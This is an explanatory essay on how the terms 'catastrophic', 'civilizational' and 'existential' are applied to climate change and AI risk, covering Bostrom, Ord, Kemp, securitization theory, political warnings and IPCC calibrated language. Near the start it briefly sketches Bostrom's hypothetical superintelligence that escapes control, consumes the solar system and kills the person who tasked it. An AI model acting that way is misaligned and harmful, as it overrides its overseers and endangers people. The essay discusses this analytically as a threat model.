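# How climate change and AI came to be called existential threats, and what the wording did

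## What do "catastrophic", "civilizational" and "existential" mean?

Many scientists and political leaders call climate change an existential threat, and since 2023 a similar claim about artificial intelligence (AI) has reached a wide public. Other scientists reject the label for one or both risks. Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as how far the planet may warm or whether people can keep control of very capable machines, but a good deal of it is about words. Four experts who could be describing the same future climate use the term differently. In Gizmodo's *Is Climate Change an Existential Threat?*, the climatologist Michael Mann answers yes, but adds that extinction seems very unlikely except in the most severe scenarios; he is thinking of the collapse of civilization. Kennedy Mbeva, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, keeps the strict sense for threats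 to humanity but allows that a small island state may face an existential threat of its own. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, finds it an "abuse of the phrase" to apply "existential risk" to disasters that humanity survives. The psychologist Renée Lertzman means that climate change makes people ask what a human life is for.

People arguing about climate usually refer to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set it up in 1988, and it has 195 member governments. It reviews published research but conducts none itself. The IPCC (2024) describes its assessments as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. Its seventh round of assessments began in July 2023.

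In this dispute, "AI risk" means the possibility that very capable systems escape human control or give a few people lasting control over everyone else, rather than the everyday harms of software. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a scenario of each kind. In the first, engineers build a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, and ask it to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. In the second, a small group controls the first superintelligence and permanently fixes the world's values. People survive in that scenario, so it is hard to rank on a scale that counts only deaths.

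"Catastrophic", "civilizational" and "existential" name tiers on a scale of how bad an outcome would be. In their strict sense, they don't indicate how likely the outcome is.

### Existential risk as the loss of a future

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its technical sense in 2002, when he sorted risks by scope (one person, a local group, or all of humankind) and by intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal. A global disaster is endurable if humanity could eventually recover from it, as Bostrom thought it could from a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. He added that calling a disaster endurable did not mean it was acceptable. Bostrom also classed moderate global warming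 as endurable, but he listed runaway warming, the process that may have heated Venus to about 450 °C, among possible causes of extinction.

A decade later, Bostrom (2013) gave the definition that readers will have met most often, as *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* defines an existential risk as one that could either bring the intelligent life that began on Earth to an early end or drastically and permanently destroy its "potential for desirable future development". The paper describes four classes of such risk: humanity could go extinct, stagnate permanently (for instance, after a collapse from which it never recovers), reach technological maturity in an irremediably flawed form, or reach it in good order and later ruin itself.

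Bostrom's reason for putting such different endings in one tier draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the surviving 1% could continue human history. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time, and Earth stays habitable for another billion years, there could be at least 10<sup>16</sup> more lives of normal length. Everyone alive today amounts to less than a millionth of that. Someone who accepts this arithmetic will rank outcomes by their effect on the future and give little weight to the event's death toll.

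In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortens the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He identifies three forms this could take: a world without humans, a world that has lost civilization and cannot regain it, and a world locked into a terrible form of civilization. New dark ages, "terrible though they would be", are outside the book's subject.

Specialists use "existential" for more than extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that they worry just as much about a war or pandemic that leaves a few survivors at subsistence forever, a totalitarian regime that advanced technology makes permanent, and extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support without making extinction more likely. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that such cases are not obviously about the existence of anything,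 and keeps the word largely for continuity. People often assume that the technical sense excludes climate change unless it kills everyone, but it requires permanent loss rather than extinction, so it can include climate change that leaves survivors.

### Counting deaths instead

In *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu et al., 2022), the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp and ten co-authors argued for more research on the worst climate outcomes. They called the usual definition of existential risk "deeply ambiguous", because judging whether an event has destroyed humanity's long-term potential requires first deciding what humanity ought to become, which calls for a public debate about values. They welcomed that debate but saw no need to finish it before studying how a warming climate might kill a large part of the population, so they instead proposed working definitions that an epidemiologist or a political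 scientist could apply.

| Term | Definition in Kemp and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Global decimation risk | The probability of losing 10% or more of the world's population, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within a given period of years or decades |
| Global catastrophic risk | The same, with a loss of 25% |
| Societal collapse | Significant political fragmentation or state failure, together with a fairly rapid, lasting and significant loss of capital and of the system's identity; large-scale death and illness can follow |
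| Extinction risk | The probability of human extinction within a given period |
| Extinction threat | A plausible and significant contributor to total extinction risk |

The word "existential" does not appear among their terms. The percentages are, as Kemp and colleagues admit, "partly arbitrary": 10% marks a loss with some precedent, 25% a loss without one, and both are rules of thumb. (Legislators have since set far lower bars for "catastrophic" in some AI laws.)

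The distinction Kemp and colleagues draw between a risk and a threat is perhaps more useful than the percentages. A risk is the probability of an outcome, and a threat is a "plausible and significant" contributor to that probability. By this definition, climate change could be an extinction threat even if heat, drought and flood could never kill everyone by themselves, provided that they made a nuclear war more likely or left societies too weak to recover from one. Baum makes a similar point in Gizmodo, saying that it is hard to tell whether climate change is a global catastrophe on its own but easy to see that it raises the risk of one. The definition's weakness is that "plausible" and "significant" are both ambiguous, as Kemp and colleagues concede, so a speaker who wants to call something a threat can interpret them loosely.

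*Democratising Risk* takes the complaint about values further, arguing that defining existential risk by loss of value ties the whole field to one group's idea of what is valuable. It proposes studying the risks separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. This seems right for research on mechanisms, such as crop modelling, which needs no theory of what is good. But a definition that leaves out value could miss a stable worldwide dictatorship that killed few people. Such a dictatorship would cross none of the numerical thresholds in the table and need not involve collapse or extinction. Most people would still count it among the worst things that could happen, and it is one of the main outcomes that people who fear AI worry about. Greaves notes that even people who doubt that extinction would be very bad are likely to want a word for an outcome of that kind.

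### Collapse, the tier in the middle

"Civilizational" is the least settled of the three words. In ordinary use, a civilizational collapse is a lasting breakdown of states, institutions and economies across much of the world, though humanity may survive it. The scholarly definitions mostly concern single societies. *The risk of climate ruin* quotes the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who says a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". The signs are political and economic, with central control breaking down, people specialising less, and ranks and classes blurring. Jared Diamond also counts a drastic fall in population as collapse. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines collapse as a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide its members with essentials such as food, housing and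 security.

An event can meet one of these definitions but not another. A state might break up into self-governing villages that feed themselves adequately. Tainter would call that a collapse, but it would not be one under a definition based on whether people have enough food. Collapse also doesn't fit neatly between "catastrophic" and "existential" on a scale of severity. An epidemic could kill a quarter of the world's people and leave most governments standing, while a financial and political breakdown could destroy governments and kill far fewer.

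Specialists disagree about whether the collapse of civilization counts as existential. *Existential catastrophe*, a reference entry on the effective altruism community's EA Forum, counts a collapse only if it is global and irreversible. A global collapse that people later reverse is only a global catastrophe. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) sets a lower bar and counts as existential any human-made threat that could cause "minimally, civilizational collapse, or maximally, human extinction". Mann's answer about climate change makes sense under Sears's definition, but under Bostrom's or Ord's, Mann would still have to argue that civilization could not recover.

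### Whose existence?

The threats discussed so far are to humanity, but when the government of an atoll state speaks of an existential threat, it usually means a threat to its own country. That seems a legitimate use of the term. In *The existential risk space of climate change*, Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022) base their definition on this usage. They propose that a risk is existential if it threatens the existence of a subject, which may be a person, a community, a nation state or humankind.

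They then ask how badly the risk affects that subject, and distinguish three levels. At the most severe level, the risk threatens physical survival. For example, the human body cannot withstand prolonged exposure to a wet-bulb temperature (a measure that combines heat and humidity) of 35 °C, even in ideal conditions. At the second level, the risk threatens basic needs such as water, food, health and shelter. Both levels count as existential. The third level, a threat to well-being, usually does not, though Huggel and colleagues allow exceptions. For example, Indigenous people in the Andes have told researchers that their community would no longer exist if the glaciers disappeared.

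This definition applies at any scale. The 2021 floods in western Germany were existential for a substantial number of people and for some small communities, but not for the wider society. The definition fits the way people talk, and analysts can use it without estimating what the next billion years are worth. It also makes almost every deadly disaster existential for somebody, so the word alone can no longer be used to rank risks. Huggel and colleagues recognize this and ask anyone who uses the term to specify the scale of what is at risk. Politicians and headline writers rarely do. Huggel and colleagues also observe that in public debate "existential" has come to cover risks that the IPCC would rate only high or very high.

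### Naming a threat as a political act

Political scientists ask what a speaker achieves by using the phrase. The standard account is securitization theory, set out in a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, the founders of the "Copenhagen School" of security studies. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, trace the idea to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences perform an action, as "I do" does at a wedding. Wæver argued that a leader who declares something a security threat is not only describing it but also claiming a special right to use whatever means will stop it.

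An actor, such as a head of government, a ministry or a pressure group, presents an issue as an existential threat to a "referent object", meaning the thing that needs protection. The actor addresses an audience and calls for emergency measures outside normal political procedure. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call this presentation a securitizing move. It succeeds only if the audience accepts both the danger and the measures, and many such moves fail. The Copenhagen School mostly regards success as a loss because it limits political argument, and would prefer issues to return to ordinary bargaining. Baele and Thomson recount that later scholars found the original theory too focused on single speeches by powerful people. These scholars gave audiences a more active role and added images and routine practices to the theory, such as building border fences or linking police databases.

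The referent object, or the thing to be protected, need not be humanity or even a state. In what the theorists call the societal sector it is a group's identity, and in the environmental sector it may be an endangered species, according to E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*. Some writers have extended the idea to larger objects. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, describes "macro-securitisations", in which the referent object is the planet or all of humanity. The choice of object affects which measures seem to follow. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of a widely read essay series on AI by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that presenting AI as a threat to the nation makes power and defence seem the natural answer, while presenting it as a threat to humanity shifts the emphasis to collaboration, mutual restraint and limits on sovereignty.

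*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) applies securitization theory to AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China. It treats talk of existential and systemic risk as a securitizing move that attracts attention, authority and resources. It also notes that the theory explains how AI reached the security agenda much better than what institutions do next. In China, for example, officials handle threats mainly as problems of social stability and national development.

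A second limit, more important to the dispute over wording, is that securitization theorists set aside whether the danger is real. Showing that a speech about climate or AI is a securitizing move therefore does not show that the speaker is wrong. A leader who warned of an approaching asteroid and demanded emergency powers would be making one too. COVID-19 shows that a threat can also be existential in the securitization sense but not in the literal one. Huggel and colleagues report that many experts agreed the disease did not endanger humanity's survival. It was still called an existential threat, and governments took extraordinary measures against it.

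### Four variables and one event

A single adjective thus has to convey four separate things: how bad the outcome would be, how probable it is, whose existence is at stake, and whether anyone could recover.

Severity and probability are the two most often confused. Bostrom keeps them on separate axes. Ord, cited by Huggel and colleagues, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in a million for an asteroid impact and one in thirty for an engineered pandemic. Both belong to the same severity tier, yet Ord's estimate for the pandemic is more than 30,000 times as high. An advocate who shows that an outcome would be dreadful has therefore not shown that it will happen, and a critic who replies that an existential threat is very improbable has not disputed its severity.

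The remaining confusions are easiest to see in an example. Suppose an event kills 15% of humanity, about 1.2 billion people. Food supply and other critical systems break down for several years, but societies recover within a century.

| Definition | What decides the matter | Is the event existential? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | No; it is global but endurable |
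| Ord | Destruction of long-term potential | No |
| Kemp and colleagues | Share of people killed, with disruption of critical systems | They do not use the term; the event is a global decimation, short of a global catastrophe, and may include societal collapse |
| Sears | At least the collapse of civilization | Yes, if the breakdown is bad enough to count as collapse |
| Huggel and colleagues | Threat to the survival or basic needs of a named subject | Yes for those who die, for many communities and probably for some states; debatable for humanity |
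| Securitization theory | Whether an actor presents it as an existential threat, and whether an audience agrees | The number of deaths does not settle it |

Changing the example affects each definition differently. If the same 15% die and civilization never recovers, Bostrom and Ord would call the event existential, but by Kemp and colleagues' count of deaths it would still be a decimation. If 90% die and the survivors rebuild, the event is far past the threshold for a global catastrophe, but Bostrom would still call it endurable.

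If "existential" refers to what humanity actually loses, Greaves points out, nobody can be certain during a catastrophe that it is existential, because nobody can know whether civilization will recover. One alternative is to use expected value, the average worth of all the ways the future might turn out, weighted by their probabilities. An event is then existential if it lowers that average by more than some large fraction of what immediate extinction would remove. Greaves suggests 90% but finds 50% reasonable too. Suppose that, a year after the deaths, the evidence points to a 60% chance that civilization will never recover. Suppose also that failing to recover would be as bad as extinction, and that recovery would reverse the whole loss. The expected loss is then 60% of the loss from extinction. On that year's evidence, the event is existential under the 50% threshold, even though societies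 later recover, but not under the 90% threshold.

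## Who called climate change an existential threat, and who objected?

Politicians and scientists were describing climate change as a threat to survival about thirty years before "existential threat" became the usual phrase for it. Osaka and Yoder (2020) report in an article for the environmental news site Grist, *Climate change is a catastrophe. But is it an 'existential threat'?*, that English speakers began adding "threat" to "existential" only near the end of the twentieth century. The phrase spread after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and became common in politicians' speeches in 2019. Earlier speakers talked about survival, civilization and nuclear war.

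### The death of a nation

In 1987 Maumoon Abdul Gayoom, then president of the Maldives, told the UN General Assembly that a two-metre rise in sea level would submerge virtually all of the country's 1,190 islands. "That would be the death of a nation," he said in the speech, which the Maldives President's Office publishes. He cited forecasts of a rise of about one metre within a century, and thought even this could be fatal if a storm surge added to it. That April, waves had flooded a quarter of the urban land on the capital island.

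This was a claim of the highest tier, and for the Maldives, a country of 195,000 people, it was close to literal. Most of the islands barely rise two metres above the sea, so the state could lose all its territory even if every citizen survived elsewhere. Studies that Gayoom cited estimated that a rise of one to three metres could swamp up to 27% of Bangladesh and displace up to 25 million people. Far more people would suffer there than in the Maldives, but most of the country would remain. Most of humanity lives well above the reach of any such rise, so sea level alone could not end the species.

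Later in the same speech, though, Gayoom spoke of threats to "the very survival of man". He supported the claim about the Maldives with elevations and flood records, and the claim about humanity with a much more general warning about deserts, forests and the earth's "life-support systems". He probably made the wider claim because, as he told the delegates, the Maldives could not save itself alone. A country that depends on others to cut their emissions has good reason to tell them that they are in danger too. Mohamed Nasheed, a later president, made a similarly broad claim when he told the UN Chronicle (2009) that with a sea-level rise of more than 1.5 metres "hundreds of millions of people would be dead". That seems to assume that people would stay where they were as the water rose over decades, whereas Gayoom's figure for Bangladesh counted people displaced.

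Other island representatives distinguished harm to the whole world from a threat to the survival of islands. The *Male' Declaration on Global Warming and Sea Level Rise*, adopted by a conference of small states in November 1989, said that the entire world would be "adversely affected" but that rising seas could "threaten the very survival of some island States". In 1997 a deputy minister of the Maldives called the matter one "of life and death for us", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Maldives Faces Global Warming 'Goliath'*. Huggel and colleagues found that one of the main uses of "existential" in the IPCC's 2022 report on climate impacts was to describe this threat to small islands and low-lying coasts.

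### Second only to nuclear war

In June 1988 more than 300 scientists and policy makers from 46 countries met in Toronto. The World Conference on the Changing Atmosphere (1988) concluded that humanity was conducting an uncontrolled experiment whose ultimate consequences "could be second only to a global nuclear war". That comparison suggests at least a global catastrophe, and the statement was about all of humanity. The delegates then listed milder harms: less secure food supplies, changes in where and when fresh water was available, political instability and a greater risk of international conflict. They did not predict the collapse of civilization. They expected 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming before the middle of the 21st century if emissions kept growing, and asked for a cut of about 20% in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Their "experiment" also included ozone depletion and acid rain, so quoting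 the line as a verdict on warming alone stretches it a little.

That September the Pugwash Council (1988), which speaks for a movement of scientists that grew out of alarm about nuclear weapons, issued a declaration titled "Ensuring the Survival of Civilisation". It asked scientists to worry about the destruction of the environment as they already worried about the bomb. The declaration presented the threat as one to civilization and, again, to everyone.

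### The warnings of 2018 and after

National leaders adopted this language later. *Transformative Frames for Climate Threat in the Anthropocene* (Hurlbert, 2021) describes research that found a shift from "risk" to "threat" between the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009 and the Paris summit of 2015. In Copenhagen, Barack Obama spoke about transparency and finance, while in Paris he spoke about the damage already visible in Alaska.

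Three of the best-known warnings came within three months in 2018. On 10 September the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said, "We face a direct existential threat." In the full speech, published in UN Climate Change's *UN Secretary-General Antonio Guterres Calls for Climate Leadership* (2018), he never specified who "we" are or what might cease to exist. He later mentioned "the fate of humankind", so a listener could reasonably take "we" to mean the human species. But he described no route to extinction, and he spent much of the speech on cheap renewable energy and new jobs, since "fear will not get the job done".

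Extinction Rebellion, a British protest group about to launch a campaign of civil disobedience, was more explicit in October. In a press release, *Rebellion against UK Government's criminal inaction on climate breakdown*, the group wrote that without rapid action "scientists, economists and many other credible voices" considered societal collapse and mass death inevitable and human extinction "a real possibility". It did not name the scientists. The group's *Declaration of Rebellion* (2019) refers instead to the "sixth mass extinction event", a loss of species. Its website later listed its aims as halting mass extinction and reducing the risk of "social collapse", so the group now claims a less severe threat to people than it did at its launch.

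The broadcaster David Attenborough told the UN climate conference in Poland on 3 December 2018 that, without action, "the collapse of our civilizations" and the extinction of much of nature were on the horizon, Fortune (2018) reported. He was occupying a "people's seat" and told delegates that he was there only to represent "the voice of the people", according to GBH's *David Attenborough Warns of Collapse of Civilizations at U.N. Climate Meeting* (2018).

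Scientists were issuing collective warnings too. More than 1,700 had signed a "warning to humanity" in 1992, and many more signed a second in 2017. The ecologist William Ripple then led a series on the climate. *World Scientists' Warning of a Climate Emergency* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) had more than 11,000 signatories and began from the principle that scientists have a moral obligation to warn of "any catastrophic threat". Ripple and his colleagues wrote that the climate crisis threatened "the fate of humanity", though the worst outcome they described was less than existential. They warned that chain reactions in the climate could disrupt societies and economies, "potentially making large areas of Earth uninhabitable". *The 2025 state of the climate report* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2025), which the climatologist Michael Mann co-wrote, began with "We are hurtling toward climate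 chaos", a phrase that doesn't specify a level of severity.

### Three sizes of collapse

In *Climate change and the threat to civilization*, Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo (2022) started from the warnings by Guterres, Attenborough and Ripple. They reasoned that civilization cannot exist in unlivable places, so all three were saying that climate change could make it collapse, at least in part. Yet climate science, as the IPCC summarises it, had "little at all to say", they wrote, about whether or under what conditions this could happen. Historians and archaeologists had studied the collapse of past societies, but scholars had mostly left the collapse of present ones to "journalists, philosophers, novelists, and filmmakers".

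Steel and colleagues define collapse as a society's loss of the capacity to maintain security, the rule of law and supplies of necessities such as food and water. They describe three scenarios.

| Scenario | What collapses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Local collapse | Particular vulnerable places | Civilization elsewhere, which largely adapts |
| Broken world | Many cities and some national governments, in many parts of the world | Some large cities and national governments, with persistent shortages of food and water |
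| Global collapse | All functioning nation states and virtually all large cities | A significantly smaller world population |

Their example of a local collapse is the Syrian civil war, which some researchers link to a drought that climate change had made more than twice as likely. They acknowledge that political conflict and bad government may have been just as important. They judge that Ripple's phrase "large areas of Earth uninhabitable" implies something at least as bad as the broken world scenario.

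The scenarios can also be stages of one process lasting a century or more, in which local collapses spread and the surviving states become too weak to withstand the next shock. This is probably the best defence of speakers who move from the death of a nation to the fate of the world, because an island's loss would be an early part of a general decline. It also explains why 1.5 °C of warming might be intolerable for the Maldives but not for Canada. But the defence works only if there is some mechanism by which collapse spreads from one place to the next.

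Steel and colleagues discuss three ways climate change might cause societies to collapse. Heat, drought, floods and rising seas might directly ruin farming and water supplies. Food shortages might lead to export bans or wars, which would make it harder for everyone to adapt. Or climate change might weaken societies so much that a pandemic or an unrelated war could destroy them. Historical research gives little support to the first of these, since past societies rarely collapsed from a change in climate alone. Steel and colleagues do not find this reassuring, because it means that bad governance could cause the world to collapse under impacts it would otherwise survive. They also criticise writers on collapse for ignoring successes, such as sinking cities whose inhabitants built sea defences and stayed.

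They conclude that there is "no solid basis at present" for dismissing even global collapse as too unlikely to take seriously. That seems fair, but the same lack of research means there was no solid basis for calling collapse "on the horizon" either. Peñuelas and Nogué (2023), in *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies*, blame the lack of research partly on the difficulty of assessing risks realistically and partly on a scientific culture of avoiding alarmism.

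### Grave harm without extinction

Many of the objections to "existential" have come from climate scientists who expect very serious damage. Adam Schlosser, who studies the effects of climate change on societies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), puts the chance that climate change will drive humans extinct at "very low, if not zero". In MIT Climate's *Will climate change drive humans extinct or destroy civilization?* (2023), he ranks it well below nuclear war and pandemics as an existential risk to humanity. He still expects "really, really bad" regional consequences, and accepts the word "existential" for island nations whose people may have to abandon their homeland. He understands that people use the word more widely to get attention, but finds this "a little distorted" and says it would be a tragedy if people acted only when facing extinction.

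Daniel Swain, a climate scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, also accepts the word for particular groups of people, species and ecosystems but not for humanity. His reason, he told Grist, is that physical scientists do not think warming sustains itself beyond some level, though many people believe it does. Crossing a tipping point, such as the loss of an ice sheet, could add substantially to the warming, but as far as scientists know it would not keep the planet warming forever. Guterres had warned in 2018 of "runaway climate change", which people could easily take to mean self-sustaining warming.

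The case that climate change won't cause human extinction is therefore fairly strong, but the case that it won't cause civilization to collapse is weaker, at least where it relies on the IPCC. MIT Climate points out that the panel's latest report does not include human extinction among the risks. But if Steel and colleagues are right that the underlying literature hardly examines collapse, the fact that the panel doesn't mention the end of civilization is poor evidence that civilization is safe.

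Some scientists worry more about fatalism than about accuracy. Jacquelyn Gill of the University of Maine told Grist that she was seeing eco-anxiety immobilise people "to the point of just giving up". Swain had heard from young people who believed that they would soon die because of climate change. These are anecdotes, and the young people who contacted Swain were probably a small minority. Gill wants people to think of the risk as a dimmer switch, where every bit of warming avoided saves lives, instead of an on-off switch, with humanity either doomed or safe. Her comparison describes the risk well, and "existential" describes it badly because a species either survives or doesn't.

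### Does the label justify any price?

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that politicians who call climate change an existential threat encourage measures regardless of cost, because a real existential threat to humanity, such as an approaching asteroid, would justify almost any expense. Its examples are fossil-fuel bans and green subsidies, whose costs it says exceed their climate benefits. It prefers market-based ways of cutting emissions and more adaptation in vulnerable places such as Florida.

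The asteroid in this argument is certain to hit. An equally severe but very unlikely threat would not justify paying an unlimited price, so the label alone doesn't imply what R Street fears, though an audience may well hear it that way. Comparing costs with benefits also requires some estimate of how likely the broken world is and how bad it would be. R Street is confident that humanity could meet most of its basic needs in every scenario. Steel and colleagues would say that too few people have looked for scenarios in which it couldn't. R Street concedes that the threat is existential for some island countries and many species, and that leaving the value of species and cultural heritage out of the calculation understates the case for cutting emissions.

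### The end of a way of life

Defenders of the word "existential" can reply that the objectors have chosen the wrong meaning. When Bernie Sanders called climate change an existential threat in a Democratic presidential debate in October 2019, a fact-checking site objected that scientists did not expect it to "obliterate all people on the planet". Twitter users mocked the correction as pedantic. Grist then asked about 240 of them what the phrase meant. Only about half thought it meant the possible extinction of humanity, and a quarter thought it meant a change in how people live. Grist admits the poll was "wildly unscientific", but it shows that neither reading is unusual.

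Losing a way of life is a serious matter for islanders. A later Maldivian statement to the UN, also on the President's Office website, describes an emergency that threatens "our way of life, our cultural identity, and our heritage". Some Pacific islanders are discussing moving to Australia. Those who move would survive, but their country and much of its culture might not. Schlosser himself allows that climate change could bring "a potentially existential disruption to the way of life" of many people.

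This reply makes the claim true by weakening it. The weaker claim fits the Maldives well, because people could not preserve what is lost by moving away. It fits a family in the northeastern United States much less well, and if "existential" covers any large change in how people live, industrialisation was existential too. Perhaps half the audience understood Sanders to be making the claim his critics were answering.

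### "Civilizational" as a middle term

Some speakers deliberately described climate change as a threat to civilization, worse than a disaster but short of extinction. Mann, a long-standing critic of climate fatalism, told Gizmodo that climate change threatens civilization together with pandemics and disinformation, and that worsening extreme weather could destabilise societies even if no tipping point were crossed. Steel and colleagues wanted researchers to study threats of this severity. *Climate Change, Health and Existential Risks to Civilization*, a review of the health literature from 1989 to 2013, stressed, however, that a heatwave is unlikely to bring down a civilization without social causes such as conflict.

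Baum, whom Gizmodo also asked, gives a deeper reason to worry about this tier. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, but civilization arose only in the last 10,000 to 12,000, when the climate was unusually warm and stable. People invented farming separately in at least five or six places during that period, which suggests that they needed the stability. An industrial society may not need it as much, since starting a civilization may require stricter conditions than sustaining one.

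Extinction Rebellion moved towards the middle term, "civilizational", but people who had objected to "existential" often objected to that as well. MIT Climate answers "almost certainly not" to both halves of its question, and 80,000 Hours' *Climate change*, a guide from a careers charity, finds nothing in the IPCC's report suggesting that civilization will be destroyed. Baum prefers "global catastrophic risk", which doesn't require saying whether anything has ceased to exist.

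Part of this disagreement is about how much must be lost before civilization counts as having collapsed. MIT Climate expects civilization to "carry on in some form". It also carries on in the broken world, though in fewer cities, which are short of food and water. Someone could therefore accept MIT Climate's answer, which clearly rules out only global collapse, and still think the broken world possible.

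## How does the IPCC word severe and unlikely outcomes?

People on both sides of the argument about collapse cite the IPCC. The IPCC uses one set of terms for how sure it is of a finding and another for how much harm would follow, and readers easily mistake the first for the second. "Very unlikely" and "low confidence" can both sound reassuring, though neither describes how much harm an outcome would do.

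### From evidence to a probability

The IPCC calls its vocabulary for certainty "calibrated language", a fixed set of terms with defined meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules in four pages. It was written for the reports of 2013 and 2014, but the Sixth Assessment, published between 2021 and 2023, followed the same steps, which the IPCC presents as a diagram.

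IPCC authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the agreement as low, medium or high. If the evidence is limited and the agreement is low, they report only those two ratings.

Otherwise they can combine the ratings into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". No formula sets the level, so two teams could give different levels to the same pair of ratings, although more evidence and agreement should raise it. Confidence is not a probability, and "high confidence" doesn't mean, say, an 80% chance. Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to present findings of low or very low confidence only for "areas of major concern". A low-confidence statement is therefore often in a report because its subject is serious.

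IPCC authors use the likelihood scale if they can put a number on a finding and have high or very high confidence in that number.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (optional) | More than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
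| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, and a reader who sees "unlikely" can't tell whether the authors have 30% in mind or 3%.

The IPCC's 2013 report found that greenhouse gases "likely" warmed the earth's surface by between 0.5 and 1.3 °C from 1951 to 2010. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (2023), the philosopher Corey Dethier explains that this finding relied on two statistical studies, each of which gave a range at the 90% level. The IPCC took the narrowest range, to one decimal place, that covered both. By the table, a 90% range is "very likely", but the IPCC made a judgement to lower the term to "likely" to allow for "residual sources of uncertainty". Dethier suggests that one such source was that both studies had to estimate the warming pattern of each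 cause, usually from climate models, and had no perfect way to allow for errors in those estimates.

### Confidence in a probability

Mastrandrea and colleagues expected IPCC authors to give either a confidence level or a likelihood in most cases, but authors sometimes give both. The 2013 report gave both for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. It described sensitivity as likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5 °C (high confidence), extremely unlikely to be below 1 °C (high confidence) and very unlikely to be above 6 °C (medium confidence).

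The meaning of medium confidence in a probability of 0–10% is not obvious. If there is at least a 66% chance that sensitivity lies between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, the chance that it lies outside that range is at most about a third. High confidence in the range should therefore give high confidence that a value above 6 °C is at least "unlikely". The two statements are consistent if confidence applies to the probability claim and falls as the claim becomes more precise. On that reading, the IPCC had very strong evidence that the chance was below a third and fairly good evidence that it was below a tenth, and both could be useful to someone planning for bad outcomes.

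IPCC authors don't seem to share this reading. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked contributors to the Sixth Assessment what range of probabilities they took each phrase to mean. When "likely" came with "high confidence", half of the ranges they gave fell inside the official 66–100%. With "medium confidence", only 18% did. For "very unlikely", 42% of ranges matched the official one with high confidence and 20% with medium. Medium confidence made the ranges wider and moved them towards 50%. Respondents seemed to treat weak evidence for a low probability as a reason to raise it, which is sensible but doesn't follow the official scale. One respondent refused to use either confidence or likelihood terms and reported only evidence and agreement.

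The IPCC draws on more than one kind of probability. For the warming that humans caused by 2010–2019, the Sixth Assessment used three studies, with ranges of 0.89–1.17 °C, 0.92–1.30 °C and 0.94–1.22 °C, and reported 0.8–1.3 °C as "likely". The first study was Bayesian, so its range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, given the evidence and some starting assumptions. The second used classical statistics, in which the 90% is how often the method would capture the true value over many uses. Dethier concludes that "likely" expresses only how well a claim fits the evidence by the best method available. Multiplying such a probability by a loss, as in cost-benefit analysis, requires a further assumption.

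### How the reports grade severity

The IPCC's likelihood terms convey little about harm. Kause and colleagues discuss two IPCC sentences that both use "very unlikely". One is about a collapse this century of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northwards. Such a collapse would disrupt the climate of several continents. The other is about average temperatures in 2016–2035 being more than 1.5 °C above those of 1850–1900, which would have meant somewhat faster warming than the IPCC expected.

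To describe severity, the IPCC has used five "reasons for concern" since 2001. They are risks to unique and threatened systems such as coral reefs, risks from extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total damage worldwide, and "large-scale singular events". The IPCC defines these events as relatively large, abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes, such as the disintegration of an ice sheet. For each reason, authors judge how much warming would raise the added risk from undetectable to moderate, high and very high. They draw the results as columns that darken from white through yellow and red to purple, known as "burning embers".

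The Met Office's *Reasons for concern*, a guide from Britain's weather service, gives the Sixth Assessment's thresholds for large-scale singular events.

| Change in the level of risk | Warming above pre-industrial levels | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable to moderate | 0.7–1 °C | High |
| Moderate to high | 1.5–2.5 °C | Medium |
| High to very high | 2.5–4 °C | Low |

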